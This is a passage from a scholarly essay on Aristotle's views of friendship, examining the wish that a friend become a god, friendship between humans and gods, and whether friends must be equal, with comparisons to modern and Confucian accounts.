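The reply works only if the change is of that more radical kind. If becoming a god altered only a man's character, he would still be there to benefit, and his friend would again have a reason to wish it. It would not help Aristotle to say that any great change of character produces a new individual, because his advice to help a corrupted friend reform would make little sense if the reformed man were someone else.

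The most serious difficulty comes from what Aristotle says about the intellect. In IX.4 he says that the thinking part of a man is, or is most of all, his real self. In X.7, which Flannery quotes, he calls the intellect divine and urges people to make themselves immortal as far as they can, rejecting the advice that mortals should think only of mortal things. If a man is above all his intellect, and a god's life consists of contemplation, a friend who became a god might lose his body and appetites but keep what was most himself.

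Aristotle can reply that the qualification "as far as they can" matters. In X.8 he says that human beings are happy to the extent that their activity resembles that of the gods. A man can resemble a god without becoming one. Flannery likewise concludes that, for Aristotle, a man could become a friend of God only by ceasing to be a man. This reply keeps the two passages consistent, but it makes the limit on what we may wish hard to find, because a man can wish his friend more and more of the contemplative life and nobody can say how much is too much for a human being.

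### Wishing good most of all to oneself

Aristotle then adds that perhaps a man will not wish his friend even all the greatest human goods, because everyone wishes good things for himself most of all. This second restriction comes from self-love, and it can apply even where the friend would survive and benefit.

Aquinas, in sections 1636 to 1638 of his commentary on Book VIII, treats identity and self-love as two separate solutions to the puzzle. The first is that we wish our friend the best goods as a man, "not as he is changed into a god". The second is that it is unreasonable to wish him goods that would make us lose his friendship, because a friend is himself a great good and we each wish good to ourselves most of all. Aquinas thus makes self-love a reason for claim 5. Aristotle's words "perhaps not all" suggest a slightly different role for self-love. He has already excluded godhood,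 and he seems to be asking whether self-love excludes some human goods as well.

Aquinas also extends the question to the chapter's three earlier examples of a great interval, asking whether men can wish their friends to be gods, kings or "most virtuous". But kings and supremely virtuous men are still human, so the appeal to identity gives us no reason not to wish a friend to become one. Only self-love gives us such a reason, and in the case of virtue this is hard to accept. Aristotle calls virtue the greatest good in IX.8, so a man who hoped that his friend would improve only a little, for fear of losing him, would be a poor friend.

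Aristotle has a better answer when the good wished for is virtue, because one person's becoming more virtuous does not leave less virtue for anyone else. A good man can therefore wish that he and his friend improve together, which need not open a gap between them.

He could try the same solution here and wish that both of them become gods. In Greek myth Polydeuces shared his immortality with his brother Castor, so the idea would not have been strange to Aristotle's audience. If both friends became gods, neither would be far above the other, and self-love would give him little reason to reject a wish that included himself. The appeal to identity would still rule out the wish, because neither man would survive the change. That appeal is therefore the more general reply, although self-love covers some human cases that it does not.

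The two replies are compatible. Considerations of identity determine what is good for the friend, and self-love limits which of those goods a man will wish him at his own expense. A wish limited in this way can still be for the friend's own sake, because the reason for wishing someone well does not determine how much one would sacrifice for them. A woman can wish her sister well for her sister's sake, for example, and still not wish her the one post for which they have both applied.

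Still, the replies give very different impressions of friendship. If identity stops the wish, a friend wants everything that could really benefit the other, but if self-love stops it, he knows of a benefit and does not want the other to have it.

Millgram narrows this difference by taking Aristotle's description of a friend as "another self" almost literally. Friends help make each other virtuous, he argues, so each loves the other somewhat as a parent loves a child, and the friend's happiness is part of his own. A man who wished his friend well would then also be wishing himself well. This would not show that he wishes them both good equally, and Aristotle says a man puts himself first. Millgram would not endorse the view he finds in Aristotle, because he thinks it gives self-love too large a role.

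### Heracles' mother and the limits of wishing

Aristotle gives a contrary example in the *Eudemian Ethics* (1245b26–31). He says that friends want to be together and to be happy, and would choose both if they could. If they cannot have both, they choose as the mother of Heracles might have done, preferring her son to be a god rather than stay with her as a slave of Eurystheus, the king for whom he performed his labours.

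The example of Heracles' mother conflicts with both replies in VIII.7. She prefers *him* to be a god, so she assumes that he would still be Heracles, and she puts his good before her wish to have him near her. But Aristotle is borrowing a story that his readers knew, and he need not believe that a man could survive such a change. The alternative for Heracles is also slavery, so we cannot infer from her choice whether she would want a free and happy son to leave her and become a god.

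A few lines later Aristotle says that companionship with a lesser good is preferable to separation with a greater one. If this held without exception, it would seem to count against the mother's choice. He may mean that companionship has a value of its own, so a friend's gain from leaving must be large to outweigh it. A slave who becomes a god gains enough, but a man who becomes slightly richer may not. Aristotle admits that people disagree because the exact value of companionship is unclear. Some think that friends should share everything, while others object that this would make it better to suffer extreme misfortune together than to prosper alone.

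Heracles' mother is willing to wish that her son become a god, though this would end her life with him. Cohoon (2017), in *Friendship and the Divine Wish*, argues that such a wish belongs to complete friendship. On his reading, Aristotle himself replies that complete friends wish each other many great goods but not godhood, because godhood would destroy the friendship. Earlier commentators, he says, approached the question from outside, by asking whether the friends could still make each other an equal return. Cohoon starts instead from the friends' virtuous activity, which he argues gives Aristotelian grounds for keeping the "divine wish" as a limit that helps to make the friendship what it is. On this account, complete friends wish each other a good beyond the human and beyond their friendship, even though they can act for each other only within human bounds.

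This proposal is attractive because it would be odd if a friend's goodwill stopped when it meant losing the friendship, as though he had wished the other well only on condition of keeping him. One could then accept claims 1 to 4 of the original puzzle and reject claim 5. Aristotle's view that people can wish for the impossible also supports the proposal, because a wish can express how much good a man wants for his friend even if neither of them expects it to come true.

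But rejecting claim 5 answers only the objection from self-love. If a god would be someone else, the friend would no longer exist to receive the good, so a man who wished him to become one would not be generously giving him up for the friend's own good. A defender of the divine wish must therefore either show that the friend could survive becoming a god, perhaps by appealing to Aristotle's remarks about the intellect, or explain how the wish could be for the friend's sake if he could not. Aristotle's texts give some support to the idea that the friend could survive, but his explicit statement in VIII.7 is against it.

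### A friend who could be king

The effect of self-love is easier to judge in a case where the friend would clearly remain the same person. Suppose two equally good men are friends, and a distant city wants one of them as its king. If he accepts, he will live among guards and officials, and the two will hardly meet again. The city's envoys ask the other man whether his friend should take the throne, and will follow his advice.

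A friend who became king would still be the same human being, so the appeal to identity does not count against wishing him the throne, but his own need for friends might. In IX.9 Aristotle calls friends the greatest of external goods and says that nobody would choose to have every good thing if he had to enjoy them alone. If the throne would leave the new king friendless, the other man could advise against it for his friend's sake. Rackham's idea that the one who rises loses a good therefore fits kings better than gods. But a king might find new friends, and this reason for advising against the throne would then be much weaker.

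Suppose he would find them, and the throne would be good for him. The only reason left for advising against it is that the other man would miss him. On the self-love reply as Aquinas understands it, the other man should not wish his friend to become king. Yet in IX.8 Aristotle describes a good man who gives up wealth, honours and offices to his friends, and who will even die for them if necessary. Aristotle calls this man a lover of self in the best sense, because he gains something nobler than what he gives up. He would surely tell the envoys to choose his friend, even if he was sorry to see him go.

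Self-love can therefore support the wish as well as oppose it, depending on what a man most wants for himself. A man who most wants to keep his companion will hope that the envoys choose somebody else, but one who most wants to act nobly will put his friend's good first. Aristotle's remark that everyone wishes good most of all to himself is plausible if it describes how most people feel. But it conflicts with what he says in IX.8 if it is meant as a reason for a good man to want his friend passed over.

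## Aristotle's other remarks on friendship with gods, and how commentators reconcile them

In VIII.7 Aristotle treats the gods as the clearest case of beings too far above us to be our friends. Elsewhere he speaks of friendship between gods and human beings as though nobody would dispute it, and in both the *Nicomachean* and the *Eudemian Ethics* the two kinds of remark stand in the same book. These are the main passages, together with one from the *Magna Moralia*:

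| Passage | Claim | Friendship with gods? |
|---|---|---|
| *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.7, 1158b33–1159a5 | People separated by a great interval are not friends, least of all human beings and gods. | No |
| *Magna Moralia* II.11, 1208b26–31 | Friendship requires that love can come back, and a god does not return it. It would be strange to say that one loved Zeus. | No |
| *Eudemian Ethics* VII.12, 1244b7–10 | God needs no friend, and so will not have one. | No |
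| *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.12, 1162a4–5 | Human beings have a friendship towards gods, as children have towards parents. | Yes |
| *Eudemian Ethics* VII.10, 1242a31–35 | The friendship of father and son is like that of a god and a human being. | Yes |
| *Eudemian Ethics* VII.3, 1238b18–30 | A god's superiority gives rise to a kind of friendship, and it is ridiculous to reproach him for not returning love equally. | Yes, an unequal one |
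| *Nicomachean Ethics* X.8, 1179a22–32 | Whoever lives by the intellect is dearest to the gods. | Affection, at least |

All three passages deny that gods and human beings are friends, but for different reasons. VIII.7 appeals to the distance between them, the *Magna Moralia* says that gods do not love in return, and *Eudemian Ethics* VII.12 says that God lacks nothing. Only the first reason depends on degrees of worth, since a god barely better than the best human being might still need no friends and not return anyone's love. The other two passages therefore do not support VIII.7's explanation.

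### Loving a god who does not love equally

The *Magna Moralia* goes furthest, claiming that people are mistaken when they believe in friendship towards gods and lifeless things. A god would then be no more a friend than the wine in VIII.2. The *Magna Moralia* denies even that people love Zeus, though they can love wine. It does not explain why a god could not return love, or why it would be strange for a human being to love a god. Perhaps the second would be strange because loving someone means trying to get him good things, and nobody can get Zeus anything he lacks.

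In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle assumes that people love God. His first example of friendship between unequals in VII.3 (trans. Kenny 2011) is a god's superiority over a human being. He calls it ridiculous to reproach God for not returning love in the same way, but even that complaint presupposes that somebody loves God. He compares it to a subject's complaint against his ruler, whose role is to receive love and not to give it, "or at least to give it in another way". Those last words leave room for a god who gives something back.

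Kenny remarks in his introduction that the *Magna Moralia* follows the thought of the *Eudemian Ethics* closely but misunderstands it in places, as a student's lecture notes might. The passage about Zeus could be an example, if a student heard that God need not return love equally and wrote that he does not return it at all. This is a guess, but the doubts about who wrote the *Magna Moralia* are reason enough not to let the passage outweigh what Aristotle says elsewhere.

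In his discussion of families in VIII.12, Aristotle says that children's friendship towards their parents, like that of human beings towards gods, is towards something good and superior. He explains that parents have given their children the greatest benefits, since they are the cause of their existence and upbringing. He presumably thinks something similar of the gods, because he groups debts to gods with debts to parents in VIII.14. In VIII.10 he also approves of Homer's calling Zeus "father", because a father cares for his children as a good king cares for his subjects.

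VIII.12 describes the friendship of human beings toward the gods, while *Eudemian Ethics* VII.10, in Flannery's translation, describes that of God toward man. Flannery combines the two into a two-sided relationship. This is reasonable, but the passages come from different treatises, and neither describes both sides.

The passage in X.8 follows the argument that human beings are happy so far as they resemble the gods in contemplation. If the gods care about human affairs, as they seem to, Aristotle expects them to delight in the intellect, the best thing in us and the most akin to them, and to reward the people who love and honour it most. So the philosopher resembles the gods, values what they value, and receives benefits from them, which is much of what friends have in common.

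Yet being dear to someone is not the same as being his friend. *Theophilestatos*, "dearest to the gods", describes only how the gods feel about the philosopher. Friends must also know of each other's goodwill. Aristotle introduces the gods' care with an "if", and a philosopher who only has reason to think that the gods favour him is a little like the stranger in VIII.2 who does not know that his goodwill is returned.

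The philosopher and the gods also do not contemplate together. Houston (2020), in *Divinity, Noēsis, and Aristotelian Friendship*, argues that human beings reach something analogous to divine contemplation through complete friendship, because friends share their thoughts and come to know themselves and the world better through each other. If Houston is right, people become more like gods partly by having human friends. This agrees with Aristotle's warning near the end of *Eudemian Ethics* VII.12 against inferring that a good man needs no friends because God needs none. Aristotle's reason is that our well-being involves something other than ourselves, whereas God is his own well-being.

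### Having a friendship and being friends

Flannery reconciles the passages by distinguishing between having a friendship and being friends. He takes the distinction from *Eudemian Ethics* VII.4 (1239a4–5), where Aristotle says that equal and unequal relationships are both friendships (*philia*), but that only equals are friends (*philoi*). God gives people life, happiness and knowledge, and they honour him for it, so a friendship exists between them. But they are not companions, and no human being can call himself God's friend. On this reading, Aristotle means the relationship when he speaks of friendship with gods, and it is the companionship that he denies in *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.7.

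The rest of VII.4 shows that Aristotle meant the distinction seriously. He says it would be absurd for a grown man to be a friend of a child, even though they love each other, so mutual love is not enough to make two people friends. He then turns to excessive differences, the closest the *Eudemian Ethics* comes to the great interval of *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.7. Here even the inferior do not claim that the other should love them back, or not to the same degree, and Aristotle finds it plainly absurd to claim this of God. In the *Nicomachean* version the inferior do not claim to be friends, whereas in the *Eudemian* version they give up only the claim to equal love or to any love in return, which is compatible with a friendship.

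The Greek of VIII.7 also gives Flannery some support. From the mention of the great interval to the end of the chapter, Aristotle speaks only of *philoi*, "friends", and does not use the noun *philia*. One sentence is doubtful because its verb has no stated subject. In it, Aristotle says that much can be taken away and "it" still remains, but not when one party is as far off as a god. Peters's translation takes the subject to be friendship, which is the natural reading. If that is correct, the friendship itself ends at the distance of a god, and not only the companionship.

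A bigger difficulty is that the distinction does not fit the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Flannery suggests that VIII.7 rules out only friendships based on equality. But a father and his young son cannot have that kind of friendship either, and Aristotle begins the chapter with them as an example of unequals whose friendship can last. If being friends required equality, even a small gap would prevent it, and Aristotle would have had no reason to mention a great interval. He also calls unequal people friends in VIII.13.

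Flannery's solution can survive this objection if the distinction between being friends and having a friendship is drawn in a different place. In the *Eudemian Ethics* it separates equals from unequals. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* it would separate unequals who are close enough to be friends, such as father and son, from those who are not, such as a human being and a god. Those who are too far apart to be friends could still have a friendship in which one side gives benefits and the other gives honour. But this requires taking the distinction from one treatise and altering it to fit another. Aristotle never states it in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and in VIII.2 he describes *philia* itself as reciprocated goodwill.

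There is an ancient precedent for this kind of borrowing. *On Aristotle Nicomachean ethics 8*, a volume of translated commentaries that includes Aspasius's, reports that he asked whether a single definition could cover every friendship. He decided that friendships of use and pleasure are defined by reference to the primary kind. Aristotle gives this answer in the *Eudemian Ethics*, using the word "medical" as an example, but not in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aspasius was discussing the three grounds of love, not gods, so he is a precedent for Flannery's method but not for his conclusion.

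VIII.12 can be explained more simply, without the *Eudemian Ethics*. Aristotle often uses *philia* for what one person feels towards another, as when he says in VIII.7 that a father's friendship for his son differs from the son's for his father. Konstan finds this sense of the noun close to "love", and Pangle (2003) notes in *Aristotle and the Philosophy of Friendship* that it can extend even to inanimate things. In VIII.12 Aristotle literally says that human beings have *philia* "towards" gods. If he means that they love and revere the gods, he can consistently deny that the gods are their friends.

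This solution works less well for *Eudemian Ethics* VII.10, where Aristotle compares whole relationships and puts God in the position of a father or benefactor. Flannery's distinction explains that passage better, since Aristotle draws it himself six chapters earlier. On either solution, VIII.7 does not rule out loving and honouring the gods.

Aquinas gave a different answer in his disputed question on charity. To the objection that God is infinitely far above us, he replied that charity belongs to a human being not as human but as someone who "becomes God" by sharing in grace.

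### The shepherd king

Flannery illustrates his distinction with the king of VIII.11 (1161a11–14), who cares for his subjects as a shepherd does for his sheep. Flannery says that a certain friendship can exist between a shepherd and his flock, but that this does not make the sheep his friends. He thinks the same is true of God and human beings. God can be fully good without being our companion, because his goodness is why he benefits us at all.

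The distinction also resolves the apparent conflict between this king and the one in VIII.7, whose lowest subjects do not claim to be his friends. On Flannery's reading, a king can have a friendship with a whole people because he can benefit all of them, while still being friends with only a few.

But the sheep are a poor example. Later in the same chapter Aristotle denies that there is any *philia* towards a horse or an ox, and he would presumably say the same of sheep. He compares the king to a shepherd because both take care of those in their charge, which he says is why Homer called Agamemnon "shepherd of the people". The comparison does not commit him to friendship between shepherd and sheep.

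Subjects can honour their king, which sheep cannot do for a shepherd. In *Eudemian Ethics* VII.10, Aristotle says that honour makes up for a superior's greater services, and that a subject owes it to a natural ruler "or god". He thus applies to gods the same remedy for inequality that he applies to rich or powerful friends. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that remedy stops working at some disparity smaller than the one between humans and gods. Flannery can explain this too, since honour might balance a friendship without making the two parties friends. Still, a reader who had only the *Eudemian Ethics* would not guess that a god is too far above humans for proportion to help.

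### A god who thinks only of himself

In Book XII of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle describes a first mover, the unmoved source of all change, who thinks about himself and whose thinking is "thinking on thinking." A god cannot have goodwill for people he knows nothing about, so one could suppose that Aristotle has two conceptions of the divine. In allowing friendship with gods, he would mean the gods of Greek religion, who accept sacrifices and reward the good, and in denying it, he would mean the first mover, who takes no interest in us.

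The best evidence for this is in *Eudemian Ethics* VII.12 (1245b14–19), where Aristotle argues that a good man should not imitate God by doing without friends. A man who did so would also have to stop thinking about anything but himself, because God is too great to think of anything else. This god is clearly not the Zeus who watches over guests and suppliants, and it is hard to see how he could wish anybody well.

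However, Aristotle's wording does not follow the division this theory requires. The benefactor of *Eudemian Ethics* VII.10 is "God" in the singular, like the solitary thinker two chapters later. In VIII.7 Aristotle shifts from "the gods" to "God" within a few lines while making the same point about both. In X.8 the gods who may reward the philosopher are the same gods whose whole activity, he has just argued, is contemplation. The *Magna Moralia* fits the theory worst, because there the god whom nobody loves is Zeus. If Aristotle did have two conceptions in mind, he switched between them without warning and sometimes used one where the theory predicts the other.

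Flannery thinks there is only one god in these texts, who thinks about himself and also knows and governs the world. He points out that Aristotle criticises Plato's Forms for having no effects, and offers the first mover as something that does have them. In the *Physics* Aristotle praises Anaxagoras for saying that Mind must be unmixed with the world to control it. In Book I of the *Metaphysics* he says that God possesses the knowledge of first causes and is not too jealous to share it. Flannery adopts Aquinas's solution that God knows everything else by knowing himself.

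These texts are better evidence that God affects the world than that he cares about it. In *Metaphysics* XII.7 the first mover causes motion as an object of love does, and someone can be loved, and change the lover's life, without knowing it. Flannery also relies on a sentence in XII.9 in which, as he translates it, God thinks about himself because he is "the most powerful". But the Greek word (*kratiston*) can equally mean "best", and translators usually take it that way. On that reading, the sentence is about the quality of God's thought, not his influence.

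The passage in *Eudemian Ethics* VII.12 is the most awkward for him. He says that very few texts point to a god shut up in himself, but this one does, and it is in the same book as the distinction his solution depends on. He could reply that God needs no object outside himself but can still know other things by knowing himself. That is possible, but it is not the natural reading of the statement that God is too grand to think of anything besides himself.

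How much of the friendship between gods and humans survives depends on this dispute. People could love and honour a god who was unaware of them, so VIII.12 is compatible with either side. God's friendship with human beings in *Eudemian Ethics* VII.10 would be doubtful if he were unaware of them, because a benefactor can hardly be friends with beneficiaries he does not know he has. The argument of VIII.7 does not depend on what the gods know, since Aristotle mentions only how far they surpass us in good things.

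### Whether Aristotle is repeating common opinion

Greeks commonly spoke of people as dear to the gods, and Aristotle may sometimes be using their language without endorsing it. The *Magna Moralia* presents friendship towards gods as something people believe in. In X.8 the words "as it seems" translate a verb (*dokei*) that Aristotle also uses for what people generally think. In VIII.12 and *Eudemian Ethics* VII.10 he mentions the gods only as a comparison for parents, which could help his audience even if he did not believe in friendship with gods himself.

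Aspasius used this device to remove a different contradiction. His commentary, written in the middle of the second century AD, is the oldest surviving Greek commentary on any of Aristotle's works (translated by Konstan, 2006). In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle seems to say that pleasure is the supreme good, but in Book X he says that it only accompanies happiness, like the bloom on a young face. Aspasius answered that the passage in Book VII argues from reputed opinion. Natali (2007), in *Aspasius on Nicomachean Ethics*, takes Aspasius to mean that Aristotle is reporting an argument of his pupil Eudemus. Kenny and the historian Paul Moraux had thought that Aspasius was unsure who wrote that part of the work. Natali replies that Aspasius names Aristotle as the author of Book VII several times, including once just three pages later.

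If Natali is right, Aspasius, a careful ancient reader, was willing to treat an unqualified statement in the *Ethics* as somebody else's view. But he had a good reason to do so in Book VII, where Aristotle is arguing against people who deny that pleasure is good and could borrow premises for the debate. In VIII.12 Aristotle isn't arguing against anyone. He says in his own voice that human beings have a friendship towards gods, and then moves on to his next point.

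In his comments on VIII.7, Aspasius refers to the book on justice only a few lines before he discusses the wish that a friend become a god, according to Natali's list of cross-references. So he too read the remarks about gods in light of the comparison between friendship and justice. His view that no human being could turn into a god implies that gods don't merely have much more of something we already have. If so, the gods are a weak guide to what happens when two human beings are very unequal.

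Aristotle's treatment of common opinions about friendship also suggests that he would not reject friendship with gods just because it is a common opinion. In *Eudemian Ethics* VII.2 he says that the best account will show how each of the conflicting views is true in one sense and untrue in another. People say that they are dear to the gods, and they also say that a god is too far above them to be a friend. By Aristotle's method, one should look for a way for both views to be true. Flannery's distinction allows this, while the appeal to common opinion drops the first view.

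### Whether he changed his mind

In the twentieth century many scholars followed Werner Jaeger, who regarded the *Eudemian Ethics* as a genuine but immature work that the *Nicomachean Ethics* replaced. If he was right, Aristotle might have believed in friendship with gods when he was young and later abandoned the belief. His discussions of unequal friendship offer some support for this. A god and a human being are his leading example of such a friendship in the *Eudemian Ethics*, but in *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.7 they are his leading example of a pair who cannot be friends.

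But Aristotle would have had to change his mind within each work. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, VIII.12 comes only five chapters after VIII.7, and X.8 is nearly at the end. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, God is a benefactor in VII.10 and friendless in VII.12. Explaining the conflict by a change of mind therefore means assigning different dates to neighbouring chapters. Flannery objects that this method, when applied to Aristotle's remarks about God, ends up dividing single books and sometimes single sentences.

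Kenny also rejects Jaeger's dating. He argues that the three books common to both works originally belonged to the *Eudemian Ethics*, and that their historical allusions point to Aristotle's last period in Athens, when he ran his own school. If Kenny is right, the *Eudemian Ethics* is not an early work, so readers can't assume that its remarks about gods reflect an early belief.

A smaller revision is easier to accept. In the *Eudemian Ethics* Aristotle says that an excessive gap deprives the inferior of any claim to equal love, and he refuses to call even moderately unequal people friends. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he calls them friends, so he needs to say how much inequality friendship allows, and he uses the gods to illustrate the limit. Whichever work came first, he could have changed whom he calls friends without changing his view of what the gods do for human beings or what human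 beings owe them.

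## Whether friends must be equal at all

Aristotle denies that human beings can be friends with gods because he thinks friendship depends on equality, primarily equality in quantity and secondarily equality in proportion to worth. If friends need not be equal, his claim loses its support, whatever gods are like. Some modern philosophers think friends need not be equal, and they cite familiar friendships as examples.

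### Friends with and without severe intellectual disabilities

Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, define friendship by two conditions. The parties must have positive intentions towards each other, and a clear majority of their interactions must be rewarding. They define a positive intention as wanting the other's good and thinking it worth pursuing, with or without any particular feeling. The first condition excludes a con artist who befriends someone to rob them, even if he feels bad about it. The second excludes two people who wish each other well but do not enjoy each other's company.

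They offer this as a replacement for Aristotle's account, which they think demands too much. Weijers and Munn (2022) had already objected in *Human-AI friendship* that people who lack honesty or bravery still make genuine friends, and that few friendships have moral improvement as their purpose. But these objections concern complete friendship, which Aristotle also thinks is rare. His general definition is close to theirs. In VIII.6 he says that sour and elderly people may wish each other well and help each other in need, but are hardly friends, because they neither delight in each other nor spend their days together. Such people would also fail the second condition. Aristotle partly agrees about feeling too, since he says in VIII.5 that friends wish each other well from a settled state of character.

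The new definition does not mention equality, but this does not prove that friends may be unequal, because anyone who thinks they must be equal will reject the definition. The argument needs an example, and Munn and Weijers have a good one. People with severe intellectual disabilities have friends without disabilities, and these friendships are real, valuable and good for both. If such a wide gap does not prevent friendship, anyone who says that some other inequality does must explain the difference. Munn and Weijers doubt that anyone can. They cite research on how much friendship matters to people with intellectual disabilities without reporting its findings, but the example does not depend on those findings.

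Many of these friendships don't seem to be friendships of pleasure, though an Aristotelian might classify them that way. Suppose a woman has spent every Saturday for twenty years with a friend who cannot read or count. She may keep coming when her friend is ill and poor company, because she cares about her. Mooney and Williams, in *Asymmetrical Friendships*, argue that Aristotle's three kinds leave out friendships of this sort, in which people care for each other for their own sakes but lack the symmetry that Aristotelians expect between friends of character. They think such friendships are especially valuable and that Aristotle's symmetrical ones hardly ever occur.

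The best Aristotelian reply is that the two women share a human life, and that a difference in ability is not a difference in worth. They cook, swim, laugh at the same jokes and worry about the same neighbours. The one who cannot count may be the kinder or more loyal of the two. If they love each other for their kindness and loyalty, they may be nearly equal in what matters to their friendship.

Aristotle might not have accepted this reply. He ties full virtue to practical wisdom, which a person with a severe disability may lack, and in IX.3 he says that a man's friendship with someone who stays "a child in intellect" ends. His reason is that the two men no longer enjoy the same things. This is not true of the two women, so an Aristotelian can accept his reason without accepting his example.

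Another difficulty is that in VIII.11 Aristotle ties the possibility of friendship to being able to share in a system of law or be party to an agreement. Some people with severe disabilities cannot make agreements. They can still live under laws, follow rules and have rights, which may be enough given the word "or", but Aristotle does not discuss their case.

The reply therefore comes at a price. In VIII.7 Aristotle says that a great interval in "anything else" ends friendship, and his defender now has to exclude ability, at least where it does not keep two people from sharing a life. In return, the defender can meet the challenge from Munn and Weijers, because a god has no human life to share. (They also argue that AI will soon equal us, which would make the question of inequality irrelevant to AI.)

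### Whether a dog can be a friend

Munn and Weijers also cite a thesis by C. Olbrey, which argues that dogs can be our friends even on Aristotle's conception of friendship. This example threatens Aristotle's claim from the other direction, because here the human is the superior. A person is far above a dog in wisdom and power, perhaps as a god is above a person. If a person can be a dog's friend, it is not obvious why a god could not be a person's friend.

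The idea would not have surprised Aristotle's audience. Lockwood's *Aristotle on Intra- and Inter-Species Friendship* begins with the scene in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus comes home after twenty years and his old dog Argos recognises him. Argos is too weak to crawl to his master, but he thumps his tail and drops his ears before he dies.

Aristotle's two treatises seem to disagree about animals. The *Nicomachean Ethics* denies that there is friendship towards a horse or an ox. The *Eudemian Ethics* (1236b3–11) reserves the primary kind of friendship for human beings but finds the other kinds among animals too, and says that usefulness exists to a small extent between people and tame animals. Lockwood, in *Non-human animals in the Nicomachean and Eudemian Ethics*, attributes the difference to the works' aims, since the *Eudemian Ethics* explicitly considers how animals share in goods such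 as friendship and pleasure, while the *Nicomachean Ethics* is about the flourishing of human beings and gods. He thinks the two are consistent and that the *Nicomachean Ethics* does not rule out friendship with animals. This is hard to reconcile with the sentence about the horse and the ox. Aristotle goes on to make an exception for the slave as a human being but makes none for the ox, which weakens the possible reply that he excludes animals only as tools, as he excludes the slave only as a slave.

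A dog and its owner meet some conditions of the definition in VIII.2 more clearly than others. An owner who pays for the treatment of an old and useless dog wishes it well for its own sake, as nobody does with wine. The dog clearly loves the owner back. It is less clear that the dog has goodwill, but Aristotle would not rule this out. Lockwood points to passages in the *Eudemian Ethics* where animal mothers die for their young and birds share each other's sorrow. Friends must also know of each other's goodwill. A dog knows that its owner is friendly and will feed it, but it would need some idea of the owner's reasons to know that he wishes it well for its own sake.

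The clearest obstacle to friendship between people and animals is choice. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.5, Aristotle says that mutual love involves choice, and Lockwood shows that Aristotle repeatedly denies that animals other than humans can choose, because choice requires reasoning. By this standard, a person and a dog have affection for each other but are not friends. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, they can be friends of use, and Lockwood argues that people and animals can be friends only on the basis of use or pleasure.

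Even on the more generous standard, the example of the dog does little to support the case for friendship with gods. Friendships of use and pleasure can already cross wide gaps in wealth, learning and power. A man and his dog also share much of their lives, including walks, play and food. Aristotle's gods spend their time in contemplation and could not join us in any of this. The example does show that affection is possible despite great superiority, but the argument in VIII.7 does not depend on denying that.

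### Friendship by degrees

In *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, Ryland (2021) accepts that equality matters but denies that friendship ends without it. Ryland lists nine conditions that philosophers influenced by Aristotle have treated as necessary: reciprocity, empathy, self-knowledge, a shared life, special duties, affection, admiration for the other's virtue, honesty and equality. Ryland requires only mutual goodwill, since nobody is the friend of a person he is trying to harm. The rest are optional, and a friendship is stronger the more of them it has.

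Ryland illustrates the view with three imaginary friends. Bill is a colleague, and his friendship involves goodwill and shared activities such as drinks after work. May is an online pen pal, and hers involves goodwill, empathy and a sense of equality. Sam is an old friend, and his involves goodwill, empathy, shared activities, special duties and mutual acknowledgement of the friendship. Ryland regards all three friendships as genuine, but ranks Sam's first, May's second and Bill's third. Equality is listed as a feature of May's friendship but not of Sam's, so the strongest of the three does not depend on it.

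Ryland's main evidence is that people make friends across differences of class, race, sex and education. This is true, but most of these are not differences in merit, so an Aristotelian need not count them. Ryland also admits that calling a condition outdated does not show that it is unnecessary.

Aristotle accepts much of this. He says some friendships are more truly friendships than others, and that "much can be taken away" before friendship ends. He would only warn against concluding that all friendships are of one kind. In VIII.1 he says people who infer this from differences of degree rely on weak evidence, because things of different kinds can also differ in degree. Bill may be a friend of use and Sam a friend of character, however strong each friendship is. Ryland could agree, since the degrees view allows a friendship of any kind to be stronger or weaker.

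Both also set a minimum for friendship. Ryland's is mutual goodwill, so inequality can weaken a friendship but can end it only by ending the goodwill. That minimum looks too low. The strangers in VIII.2, who do not know of each other's goodwill, would count as friends to a slight degree. Even if friends must know of the goodwill, a runner and a spectator who exchange a friendly wave would still count.

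In IX.5 Aristotle says that by stretching the word one could call goodwill "inactive friendship", which becomes friendship proper when it lasts and grows into intimacy. Ryland's weakest friendships closely resemble this goodwill. A human being and a kindly god might be friends in this stretched sense, and Aristotle would have little reason to object, since his claim is that they could not become intimate. The degrees view gives no reason to think they could, because a friendship that can never include shared activities or empathy will always be weak.

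One could also set stricter conditions for friendship without making equality one of them. Hornsby's neo-Aristotelian account in *Can humans be friends with social robots?* (2025) requires mutual love and mutual recognition. Neither condition is explicitly about equality. On such an account, a great disparity of worth would prevent friendship only if it prevented mutual love or recognition, and a defender of Aristotle would have to show that it does.

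### Confucius on friends as good as oneself

Perhaps Aristotle thought friends must be equal only because the Greeks did. The Confucian tradition is a good test of this, because it gives ranked relationships so much importance. Adamson's *Can Confucians Have Friends?* describes the five cardinal relations of Mencius, who lived at about the same time as Aristotle. Four of them are ranked (ruler and subject, father and son, old and young, husband and wife), and the fifth is friendship.

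Aristotle opens VIII.7 with these four ranked relations as his examples. He calls them friendships between unequals, while Mencius lists them separately from friendship. A critic could say that equality cannot be as important as Aristotle supposed, because a great civilisation built its moral life on unequal relationships and found love and loyalty in them.

But Confucians also wanted friends to be equal. Confucius advises against having as a friend "anyone who is not as good as you are". Two people who both follow this rule can be friends only if they are equally good. Read strictly, the rule is more demanding than anything in Aristotle, who lets a better man befriend a worse one provided that love is in proportion to worth. Adamson adds that Confucius associated friendship with trust, which is mutual, and family life with one-sided virtues such as a son's devotion to his father. A Confucian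 would therefore discourage parents from trying to be friends with their children.

This raises a problem about Confucius himself, similar to the one in Aristotle's remark about the best and wisest men. Adamson reports that David Hall and Roger Ames concluded that Confucius had no peers and so no friends. Confucius grieved openly when one of his disciples died, but he referred to them by a word that means "little masters" or "sons". He evidently loved them, though whether he was their friend depends on whether we use "friend" in Aristotle's sense or Confucius's.

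Friends as good as oneself seem to have little to teach, which is odd if the purpose of friendship is to become better. Adamson answers that friends improve by pursuing the same goal together. He retells the story of the musician Bo Ya, who smashed his instrument when his friend Zhong Ziqi died, because nobody else fully understood his playing. Zhong could follow what Bo Ya was doing, as an unmusical prince could not have, but he is not described as a better musician. The story supports the view that sharing an activity requires a somewhat similar understanding of it, though not equal skill.

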